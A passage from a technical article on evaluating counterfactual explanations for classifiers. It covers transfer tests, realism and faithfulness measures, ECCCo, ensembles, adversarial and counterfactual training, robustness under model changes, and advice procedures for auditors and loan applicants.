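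There were also few runs. FastDiME's 41.1% on Square is an average over four runs, with a standard deviation of 21.3 points. If the runs vary roughly normally, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 2% to 80%, so it is unclear whether FastDiME transfers better or worse than DiME. SCE's lead over DiME on Square is too large to be explained by variation between runs. Most methods were too slow to run more than once on the other two datasets.

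Bender and colleagues deliberately trained the classifiers on misleading data, which limits how far the rates apply elsewhere. In 98% of the training images, the label matched the background in Square and the person's sex in CelebA. In Camelyon17, the label always matched the hospital that supplied the image. The classifiers therefore learned to rely on these confounders.

The 2025 study suggests that the classifier's training data makes a large difference. With an ordinary classifier for smiling, 98% of ACE's flips transferred, 91% of DiME's and 78% of FastDiME's. When Bender and colleagues added a copyright tag that correlated with smiling and trained a classifier of the same type, the rates fell to 56%, 12% and 15%. A classifier that can rely on a tag doesn't need to learn as much about what a smile looks like, which may make it easier to flip with meaningless changes. For an ordinary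 classifier, the failure may be much rarer than the 2026 table suggests.

Bender's group also has a stake in the results. It developed SCE and this version of the transfer test, and its 2026 paper introduces another method, DiDAE, which edits an image's representation in a large pretrained network. DiDAE's transfer rates were 84%, 83% and 62%. SCE has a particular advantage because its search follows one distilled copy of the classifier and the test uses another. Both copies learned from the same outputs, so a change that works on one is likely to work on the other.

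The 2026 paper shows every attempt by every method on 16 randomly drawn portraits. SCE often changed the prediction by painting masks and textures on the face that do not belong in a real photograph. These also changed the second classifier's prediction, so they contributed to SCE's high transfer rate. An artificial pattern that works on every classifier trained on the same data will always pass this test. DiME and ACE mostly changed the prediction through low-contrast alterations, which explains their lower rates.

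For this reason, Bender and colleagues give most weight to a measure called Gain. They retrain the confounded classifier with the counterfactuals and calculate what share of its remaining error on balanced test data disappears. SCE's Gain was 91% on Square but only 23% on CelebA-Blond, where DiDAE reached 36%. Gain measures how useful the counterfactuals are for repairing the classifier, but it is a poor guide to how many of them are faulty. DiME had a Gain of 69% on Square even though only 8% of the images had a flip that transferred. The procedure discards failed and outlying counterfactuals before retraining, so a few good ones may be enough to produce a high Gain.

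### The choice of target class

A test that always uses an easy target class can make a method look more reliable than it is. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues took 100 images at a time and tried to turn each into every other class. They tested five methods on MNIST and on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, using nine networks in total. Three of the methods, Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE, search the latent space of an image generator. The other two are versions of the gradient and prototype searches.

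| Method | MNIST, all targets | MNIST, at least one target | CIFAR-10, all targets | CIFAR-10, at least one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 75% | 99% |
| Gradient search | 61% | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| Prototype search | 67% | 100% | 66% | 100% |

The "all targets" columns give the share of attempts that reached the chosen class, and the other columns give the share of images for which at least one attempt did. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Some searches ran out of time, but excluding them raises these figures only to 78% and 17%.

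These rates measure validity, so they include any flips achieved by exploiting the classifier. Four of the five methods succeeded more often on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, although the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much less accurate. The higher success rates are not evidence that the CIFAR-10 counterfactuals were better images.

Kareem and colleagues also checked whether realism scores agree. They compared IM1 with the average structural similarity between a counterfactual and real images of its target class. A low IM1 and a high similarity are both meant to indicate realism, so if the scores agreed, their correlation would be strongly negative. The rank correlation was 0.01 over 22,877 MNIST counterfactuals and −0.07 over 12,353 from CIFAR-10.

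The paper adds Moran's I, which measures how closely each pixel matches its neighbors. It is near 1 for smooth areas, near 0 for random noise and −1 for a perfect checkerboard. The prototype search had the best average IM1 on both datasets but also the worst Moran's I, 0.50. One of its digits has a visible checkerboard in a corner. Moran's I can detect this kind of artifact, but a faint adversarial change hardly affects the score.

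The pair of classes also mattered for time series. *Counterfactual Transition Graphs* (Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings of finger movements and trained a separate classifier for each pair of six movements. Two gradient methods changed the prediction in 84% and 83% of attempts, while two methods that insert segments of real recordings did so in 19% and 30%.

The insertion methods almost never worked for three of the five pairs that involved handling a clothes peg. When the other movement was turning a Rubik's cube clockwise, they succeeded in 5% and 1% of attempts. One gradient method succeeded in 33%, but its results had a Mahalanobis distance of about 50 from the nearest typical recording of the target class, compared with about 6 for one of the insertion methods. The gradient method would therefore have looked better if the methods had been compared only by flip rate,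 even though its results left the data.

Zaidi and colleagues conclude that no realistic path exists between such classes. But the insertion methods may also have failed because they had too few suitable segments to choose from. Pairs of classes that were easier to tell apart tended to be harder to connect, but the correlation over the 15 pairs was weak (−0.37) and not statistically significant. The study also used only one dataset.

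### What people change

None of these scores directly measures whether a person would accept the explanation. To study this, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They showed 42 participants MNIST digits that a network had misclassified, told them the wrong and the correct label, and asked them to edit the image so that the program would classify it correctly. They also told one group to make the smallest possible changes. A pilot study with five people used simple sketches from the QuickDraw dataset.

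Delaney and colleagues then ran four methods on the same images: Wachter's gradient search, CEM, the prototype search and REVISE. People changed the images more than the methods did, and their edited images were closer to typical examples of the correct class. This is evidence against treating the smallest change as the most natural explanation.

The editing tool may account for part of the difference in size, because participants could add or erase pixels with the cursor but could hardly make a faint change to hundreds of them. The tool less easily explains why the results were more typical of the class. The edits show what people think should matter, which may not be what the network uses.

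Misclassified images are a special case because the target class is already their true class. If a network mistakes a 5 for a 3, an invisible change that corrects the prediction leaves a picture of a 5. Scores that only measure whether the result resembles a 5 can then be good even if the change explains nothing. For one of their scores, Delaney and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbor classifier on the counterfactuals and tested it on real digits. An unaltered 5 labeled as a 5 would be usable training data for that classifier. Correctly classified images are better for testing whether a method exploits the classifier, because a meaningless change leaves the picture outside the target class.

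### A checking procedure

A transfer test, a realism score and a random sample of images miss different failures, so it makes sense to use all three. The following procedure checks one counterfactual method on one classifier:

1. Draw at least 200 correctly classified test images at random. Choose the target classes in advance, either all of them or one at random for each image.
2. Run the method with fixed settings and save every result. Report the share of images whose prediction changed to the target class, and use only these in steps 3 to 5.
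3. Train several second classifiers on the original labels, with different designs and starting weights. Calculate the transfer rate for each and report the range.
4. Calculate the same rate for real images of the target classes to which the first classifier gives similar probabilities. Also calculate how often the second classifiers already assigned the original images to the target class.
5. Compare the counterfactuals with held-out real images of the target class, using features from an unrelated network. A score for each image, such as the local outlier factor with a cut-off at the 95th percentile of real images, can be turned into a rate. FID can't, but it is still useful if two equally large sets of real images provide a reference value.
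6. Draw 100 of the saved results at random, including failed attempts. Mix them with real images and ask people who do not know the target which class they see. Then show each result next to its original and ask what changed.

Suppose 180 of 200 predictions change and a second classifier agrees with 126 of the flips, or 70%. The second classifier agrees with the first on 90% of comparable real images, and it had already assigned 5% of the originals to the target class. Assume it agrees with 90% of genuine counterfactuals and 5% of meaningless ones. The share p of meaningless ones then satisfies 0.90(1 − p) + 0.05p = 0.70, so p is about 24%, or 42 of the 180 flips. The true number is higher if some adversarial changes also change the second classifier's prediction.

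The sample size in step 6 matters. If people find no faulty image among 16, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. If they find none among 100, the upper limit is 3%. Väth and colleagues recommend evaluating all outputs, including failures, because papers often print their best examples. Bender and colleagues say their own evaluation lacks a blinded study of unfiltered counterfactuals from every method.

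Disagreements between the checks help identify the problem. If the second classifiers accept an image but people still see the original class, the method may have found a pattern that works on many networks, like SCE's masks. If people see the target class but the second classifiers do not, the image may be a borderline case. If people see the original class but can name a clear change, such as a darker background, the classifier may rely on that feature. This counterfactual would be a misleading example of the target class, but it could be useful to an auditor looking for such features.

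## Choosing between a realistic counterfactual and one that shows what the model learned

A constraint that keeps counterfactuals near the data can also hide a classifier's defects. In the two-feature example with the score x1 + 5·x2, a decoder that can return only points on the data line moves the search from (−1, 0) to (0, 0). It would do the same if x2, the irrelevant feature, had a weight of 0 or 20, because x2 is zero everywhere on the line. An auditor who saw only these counterfactuals could not tell a good classifier from one whose prediction a tiny change in x2 can flip.

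Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, illustrate the problem with a handwritten 9. They trained a simple network on MNIST digits to more than 90% accuracy and used three methods to turn the 9 into a 7. Wachter's gradient search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original. A method by Schut and colleagues, which relies on the classifier's uncertainty, returned what looks like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches a generative model's latent space, returned a believable 7. The network classified all three images as a 7 with very high probability.

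The third image looks realistic partly because the generative model learned the shape of a 7 separately from the network. Someone who saw only this image might conclude that the network predicts a 7 only when the image looks like one, although it also classifies a barely altered 9 as a 7. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) gives the same warning about generative methods for image classifiers in general.

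### Plausible and faithful

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it follows p(x | y'), the true distribution of inputs in the target class y'. They call it faithful if it follows p_θ(x | y'), the distribution that the classifier with parameters θ has learned for that class. An ordinary classifier does not provide such a distribution, so they derive one from its logits, the scores that it converts into class probabilities. The energy of an input is the negative logit of the target class:

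E(x | y') = −logit_y'(x)

p_θ(x | y') ∝ exp(−E(x | y'))

A low energy therefore means a high score for the target class.

Under this definition, two classifiers that make identical predictions can have completely different "faithful" counterfactuals. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit changes all the energies but none of the predictions. If the two-feature classifier has a logit of x1 + 5·x2 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class, the energy of the positive class falls without limit in the direction (1, 5), and no proper distribution exists. Subtracting x1²/2 + 1,250·x2² from both logits leaves every predicted probability the same, but the positive class now has its lowest energy at (1, 0.002), only a tenth of a standard deviation off the line.

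### How ECCCo works

The method that Altmeyer and colleagues propose, ECCCo, minimizes

prediction loss + λ₁·distance + λ₂·E(x' | y') + λ₃·Ω(x')

The last term, Ω, penalizes uncertain predictions and comes from conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to decide which classes a classifier cannot rule out. The search has five steps:

1. Take labeled examples that the classifier has not trained on. For each one, calculate 1 minus the predicted probability of its true class. Let q be a high percentile of these values, such as the 90th.
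2. Start with x' equal to the original input x.
3. Calculate the energy of x' from the target class's logit.
4. Count the classes whose predicted probability is at least 1 − q. Ω grows as this count rises above a chosen limit, usually one. ECCCo uses a smooth version of the count so that it has a gradient.
5. Move x' a small step that reduces the whole sum, and return to step 3 until the search converges or runs out of steps.

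If q is 0.7, a class is counted when its probability is at least 30%. A prediction of 51% against 49% has two counted classes and incurs a penalty, while 80% against 20% has one and incurs almost none. With two classes, minimizing Ω therefore only makes the prediction more confident, which does not help when the boundary is tilted.

The energy term can move the counterfactual further from the data. On the first version of the two-feature classifier, with squared distance and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the energy and distance terms alone move the input from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 2.5), which is 125 standard deviations off the line. Altmeyer and colleagues also found that the energy term sometimes made ECCCo overshoot unless they regularized the term properly.

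A variant called ECCCo+ searches only along the directions in which the data vary most. This usually makes the counterfactuals more realistic, but it brings back a constraint from the data instead of the classifier.

Anyone who implements ECCCo from the paper should check the signs. The appendix omits the minus sign in the energy, and its formula for the smooth count favors the classes that fit worst. The sampling step described next also lacks a gradient symbol.

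### Measuring faithfulness

To measure unfaithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues generate inputs with low energy and calculate their average distance from the counterfactual. Each generated input starts at a random point and repeats the step

x ← x − (ε²/2)·∇E(x | y') + ε·r

where r is random noise. Implausibility is the average distance to real examples of the target class. Lower values are better for both.

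The experiments multiply the gradient by 1, which would require a noise scale ε of about 1.4, but they use only 0.01. The generated inputs therefore collect near points of low energy instead of covering the whole distribution. Each evaluation on the real datasets uses just ten generated inputs.

The next table gives the results for two ensembles on California Housing, a dataset on housing districts. One consists of ordinary networks and the other of joint energy models, whose training also lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of inputs the models generate. This additional training determines the part of the logits that doesn't affect predictions.

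| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Energy-trained: unfaithfulness | Energy-trained: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Schut's method | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo without energy | 4.03 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| ECCCo without Ω | 3.70 | 1.94 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
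| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

With ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals scored 9% lower on unfaithfulness than those from Wachter's search, but 72% higher on implausibility. Altmeyer and colleagues interpret such results as a faithful picture of networks that have learned the data badly. The results could also come from the arbitrary part of the logits, and we can't distinguish between these explanations using the table.

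With energy-trained networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were more faithful and more plausible than those from Wachter's search. But REVISE's were just as faithful as ECCCo's and more plausible, so by this measure its generative model did not reduce faithfulness. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned plausible explanations of the data. The results for California Housing fit this claim but do not show that it holds in general.

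The energy term accounts for nearly all of ECCCo's effect here. On MNIST, unfaithfulness barely differed between methods, ranging from 0.243 to 0.250 across five methods and two networks. Implausibility varied more, from 0.289 to 0.420, and ECCCo was the least plausible method on both networks.

The measure also favors ECCCo, because ECCCo's search lowers the same energy that produces the reference points. The measure also averages the distances to those points, so if they form two separate groups, a counterfactual in the empty space between the groups can score as well as one inside a group.

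A fairer test uses a classifier with a known defect and checks whether the counterfactuals reveal it. Bender and colleagues (2025) did this with the Square classifier, which had learned to rely on the background. They measured how often successful counterfactuals changed the background, relative to how often the background dominated the classifier's decisions. The ratio was 104% for their own Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, 37% for the diffusion method ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME.

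All four methods use a diffusion model, so a generative model does not necessarily hide such a defect. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from their own method, the rate fell from 104% to 55%. Backgrounds vary in real images, so a realistic counterfactual can show that a classifier relies on them. A generative model is more likely to hide sensitivity to changes that never occur in the data, like the change in x2. The rates come from only one artificial dataset, and ACE flipped too few of its images for its rate to mean much.

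### Ensembles

Someone who controls the classifier can also change it, so that even a faithful search finds realistic inputs. Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, use an ensemble of separately trained networks and average their predictions. They start from Bayes' rule:

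p(x' | y') ∝ p(y' | x')·p(x')

The ensemble estimates the first factor. For the second, the method uses the networks' agreement instead of a generative model, because separately trained networks tend to disagree far from the data. The search repeatedly changes the feature with the greatest effect on the average loss until the average probability of the target class is high enough. The printed pseudocode adds the sign of the loss gradient but should subtract it.

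Suppose one network has the score x1 + 5·x2 and another has x1 − 5·x2. Their average probability of the positive class exceeds one half only if x1 is above zero, because x2 changes the two scores by equal and opposite amounts. The search therefore has to change x1, the relevant feature. If both networks had learned a weight of 5 for x2, they would agree and the search could still leave the line.

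On breast cancer data, the method had an IM1 of 0.89, compared with 2.81 for the prototype search and 1.06 for the adversarial attack that Schut and colleagues adapted to create it. IM1 is the ratio of autoencoder errors, and lower values suggest a more realistic result. The method changed the inputs about twice as much as the other two did. On MNIST, the improvement leveled off at about ten networks. Adding adversarial examples to the training data lowered IM1 further, but the search then changed more of the image.

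Later methods build on this idea. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents a method that first reduces uncertainty due to missing data and then uncertainty due to genuine ambiguity between classes. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) reports an IM1 of 0.93 on MNIST for a newer method, compared with 1.24 for Schut's.

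These results apply only if the ensemble makes the actual decisions. A single ordinary network doesn't provide a comparable estimate of its uncertainty, which probably explains why Schut's method produced an adversarial-looking 7 in the digit example.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training discourages large weights on features that hardly vary. If an attacker can shift each feature by 0.1, a weight of 5 on x2 lets the attacker lower the score by 0.5, although normal variation in x2 changes the score by only about 0.1. After standardization, the same weight becomes 0.1 and a shift of 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.01, so adversarial training does little to reduce the weight. Whether the remedy works on tabular data can therefore depend on the choice of units.

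In the bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) tested the effect on small networks with a version of ECCCo that omits Ω. One set of searches stopped at the decision boundary, while the other continued until the gradient had almost vanished or 1,000 steps had been taken.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | Implausibility at boundary | Implausibility beyond | Housing accuracy | Implausibility at boundary | Implausibility beyond |
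|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 0.437 | 0.390 | 85.7% | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Weak attacks | 98.3% | 0.416 | 0.262 | 84.0% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| Medium attacks | 98.4% | 0.411 | 0.236 | 81.0% | 1.22 | 2.88 |
| Strong attacks | 96.9% | 0.412 | 0.221 | 77.1% | 1.20 | 2.76 |

On MNIST, adversarial training made the counterfactuals more plausible with almost no loss of accuracy. On California Housing, it helped only at the decision boundary. Training against weak attacks reduced implausibility there by 17% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while training against strong attacks reduced them by 29% and 8.6 points. When searches continued past the boundary, they ended further from real examples with adversarial training than with ordinary training.

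### Counterfactual training

In *Counterfactual Training*, the 2026 study that runs a counterfactual search during training, Altmeyer and colleagues add three terms to the usual classification loss. The main one is

E(x⁺ | y') − E(x' | y')

where x⁺ is a real example of the target class and x' is a finished counterfactual. Reducing this difference raises the classifier's score for the real example and lowers it for the counterfactual. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two effects increasingly cancel. The other terms train the classifier on unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples and keep the energies from growing too large.

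The next table compares the result with that of ordinary training on two measures. The first is the average distance from the counterfactuals to real examples of the target class. The second compares the distribution of all counterfactuals with that of real examples.

| Data | Reduction in average distance | Reduction in distribution difference | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, counterfactual training |
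|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0% | 34% | 99% | 68% |
| California Housing | 11% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 100% | 94% |
| MNIST | 6% | −70% | 100% | 100% |

The −70% figure has a standard error of 218 percentage points, so it is too imprecise to be useful. California Housing provides the clearest evidence of a benefit, because every search still succeeded. On the credit card data, 28% of searches failed after counterfactual training, and the plausibility measures cover only valid counterfactuals, so some of the improvement may come from excluding difficult cases. Altmeyer and colleagues note that longer searches can raise the success rate.

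Accuracy on unaltered test data fell substantially only on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, and the classifiers resisted adversarial attacks much better. The training takes longer, but it also worked when Altmeyer and colleagues used it only for the second half of an ordinary training run.

They can also make the classifier rely less on features people cannot change, such as age, by ignoring differences in those features when they compare x' with x⁺. With such features held fixed, the distance to a valid counterfactual fell by 66% on Give Me Some Credit and 44% on California Housing. It rose by 18% on the credit card data and 35% on MNIST, where the realistic changes were larger than the ones they replaced.

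### Inspecting a classifier

None of these remedies helps an auditor examine a classifier already in use, since a retrained classifier may lack the defect. For an auditor, an off-manifold flip is a true finding because the classifier does assign that class to that input. Bender and colleagues likewise argue that a poor image that reveals the features a classifier uses is more useful than a realistic one that does not.

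The auditor can learn more by running the search twice, once without constraints and once near the data. In the two-feature example, the unconstrained distance is 0.196 and the distance along the data line is 1, a ratio of about 5. With a weight of 20 on x2, the ratio would be about 20, and with a weight of 0 it would be 1. A high ratio means the classifier is much more sensitive to some unrealistic change than to any realistic one. The ratio depends on the units, so both searches need to use the same distance measure.

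The finding matters in practice if people can submit such inputs, for example by entering a false number of pets on a loan form. It does not show that real applicants receive wrong decisions. Retraining with new starting weights can show whether the sensitivity is specific to one training run or comes from something that persists across runs, such as the data or the model design.

### Advice that survives a new model

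An applicant may need months to follow a counterfactual's advice, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) tests whether counterfactuals remain valid under other classifiers of similar accuracy. It uses linear models and random forests on two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. It compares two methods that look for small changes, Growing Spheres and an integer-programming method, with one that searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder.

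The latent search's counterfactuals remained valid more often in every comparison except the change from a forest to a linear model on HELOC, where they did slightly worse. They also required larger changes. Pawelczyk and colleagues state that data-supported counterfactuals require changes less than twice as large as the nearest ones do, but this cannot hold in general. If x2 were always exactly zero in the two-feature data, the data-supported counterfactual would require a change of 1 and the nearest one a change of 0.196.

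For example, the methods gave different advice to an applicant who had made three payments 30–59 days late, none 60–89 days late and four over 90 days late. The integer-programming method recommended one fewer payment 30–59 days late but two more 60–89 days late. Growing Spheres recommended 2.77 payments 30–59 days late and −0.13 real estate loans. The latent search recommended no late payments, which is consistent, but she could not achieve it quickly if the late payments are already on her record.

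Realism and a safety margin protect against different changes. In the two-feature example, the point (−0.95, 0.20) has a score of 0.05, but if retraining lowers the weight on x2 from 5 to 4, its score drops to −0.15. The realistic point (0.1, 0) stays approved however that weight changes, but it would be rejected if the lender raised the approval threshold from 0 to 0.2.

*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) provides the broadest test. It uses four tabular datasets, with five networks per dataset, and tests every counterfactual on 200 changed versions of its network. The changes include new starting weights, resampled data, different architectures and small random shifts in the parameters.

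On breast cancer data, 96% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's search stayed valid after small parameter shifts, but only 50% did after the model was retrained from new starting weights. Retraining changed only 4.6% of ordinary test predictions on average, so stable test accuracy doesn't ensure that counterfactuals remain valid. A mathematical guarantee for one kind of change may not help with another. For one method with a guarantee for small parameter shifts, 94% of counterfactuals stayed valid under those shifts, but only 11% did after retraining from new starting weights.

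Returning the nearest training example with a favorable prediction worked nearly as well as the specialized methods on the breast cancer data. On the other three datasets, its survival rate was 12 to 18 percentage points lower, although it required changes of a similar size. Being realistic is therefore not enough for a counterfactual to survive, presumably because some real examples lie close to the decision boundary.

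RobX was the most reliable method, with at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals surviving in each test. It moves a candidate toward a real example with a favorable prediction until the model also gives high, steady scores to random points around the candidate. This stability requires larger changes from the applicant. On HELOC, a stricter setting raised the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without making the counterfactuals more robust.

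Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, combine realism and stability. They train 40 versions of the classifier on resampled data and average their predicted probabilities for each training example. They then train a normalizing flow to model where examples with a given average lie, and search for a nearby point in a dense region with a high average. They describe the required average as the share of models that must agree, but the two can differ. An average of 0.6 could mean that all the models agree on the class with 60% probability, or that six in ten are certain of it and the other four are certain of the opposite class.

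### A decision procedure

Start with the purpose. If an explanation has to serve both an auditor and an applicant, produce two counterfactuals and label them clearly. The choice of search then depends on what is available:

| Purpose and access | Search |
|---|---|
| Inspection, predictions only | Growing Spheres, with no realism constraint |
| Inspection, gradients and training data | Smallest change, then the same search near the data |
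| Advice, training data but no gradients | FACE or nearest real example, with a high predicted probability and a good recorded outcome |
| Advice, training data and gradients | Density limit plus a required margin in the score |
| Advice, no training data | None until the model's owner supplies data or checks the result |

An inspector can round the result to values that the system accepts and query the classifier again. The inspector can then compare the constrained and unconstrained counterfactuals, and try the unconstrained one on a retrained classifier.

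Advice needs more checks:

1. Hold fixed what the person cannot change, and limit other features to changes that are possible together.
2. Compare the counterfactual's outlier score with those of held-out real cases of the target class, and check that it is connected to a correctly classified example.
3. Restore each changed feature to its original value, one at a time. If the prediction stays favorable, the classifier did not need that change given the others, and it may come from the realism constraint.
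4. Apply the changes that are likely to happen anyway, such as two more years of age, and query the classifier again.
5. Retrain the classifier with new data samples, starting weights and any planned design changes. If 30 such versions all accept the counterfactual, the failure rate for changes of this kind could still be about 10% at the 95% confidence level.

If no counterfactual passes, the lender should tell the applicant that it has no reliable advice. It should send the unconstrained result to the people who maintain the model, not to the applicant.

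An auditor needs to know which search method and distance measure produced the counterfactual, whether it lies outside the data and how many searches failed. An applicant needs to know the date of the model, which features have to stay the same and which changes were made only for realism. For the woman who needs a balance of $14,000, the lender could write: "The model we used on March 1 would have approved you with this balance and your age, income and other details unchanged. Of 30 retrained versions, 28 would also have approved you." The lender should also say whether it will honor the advice if the model changes, and until what date.
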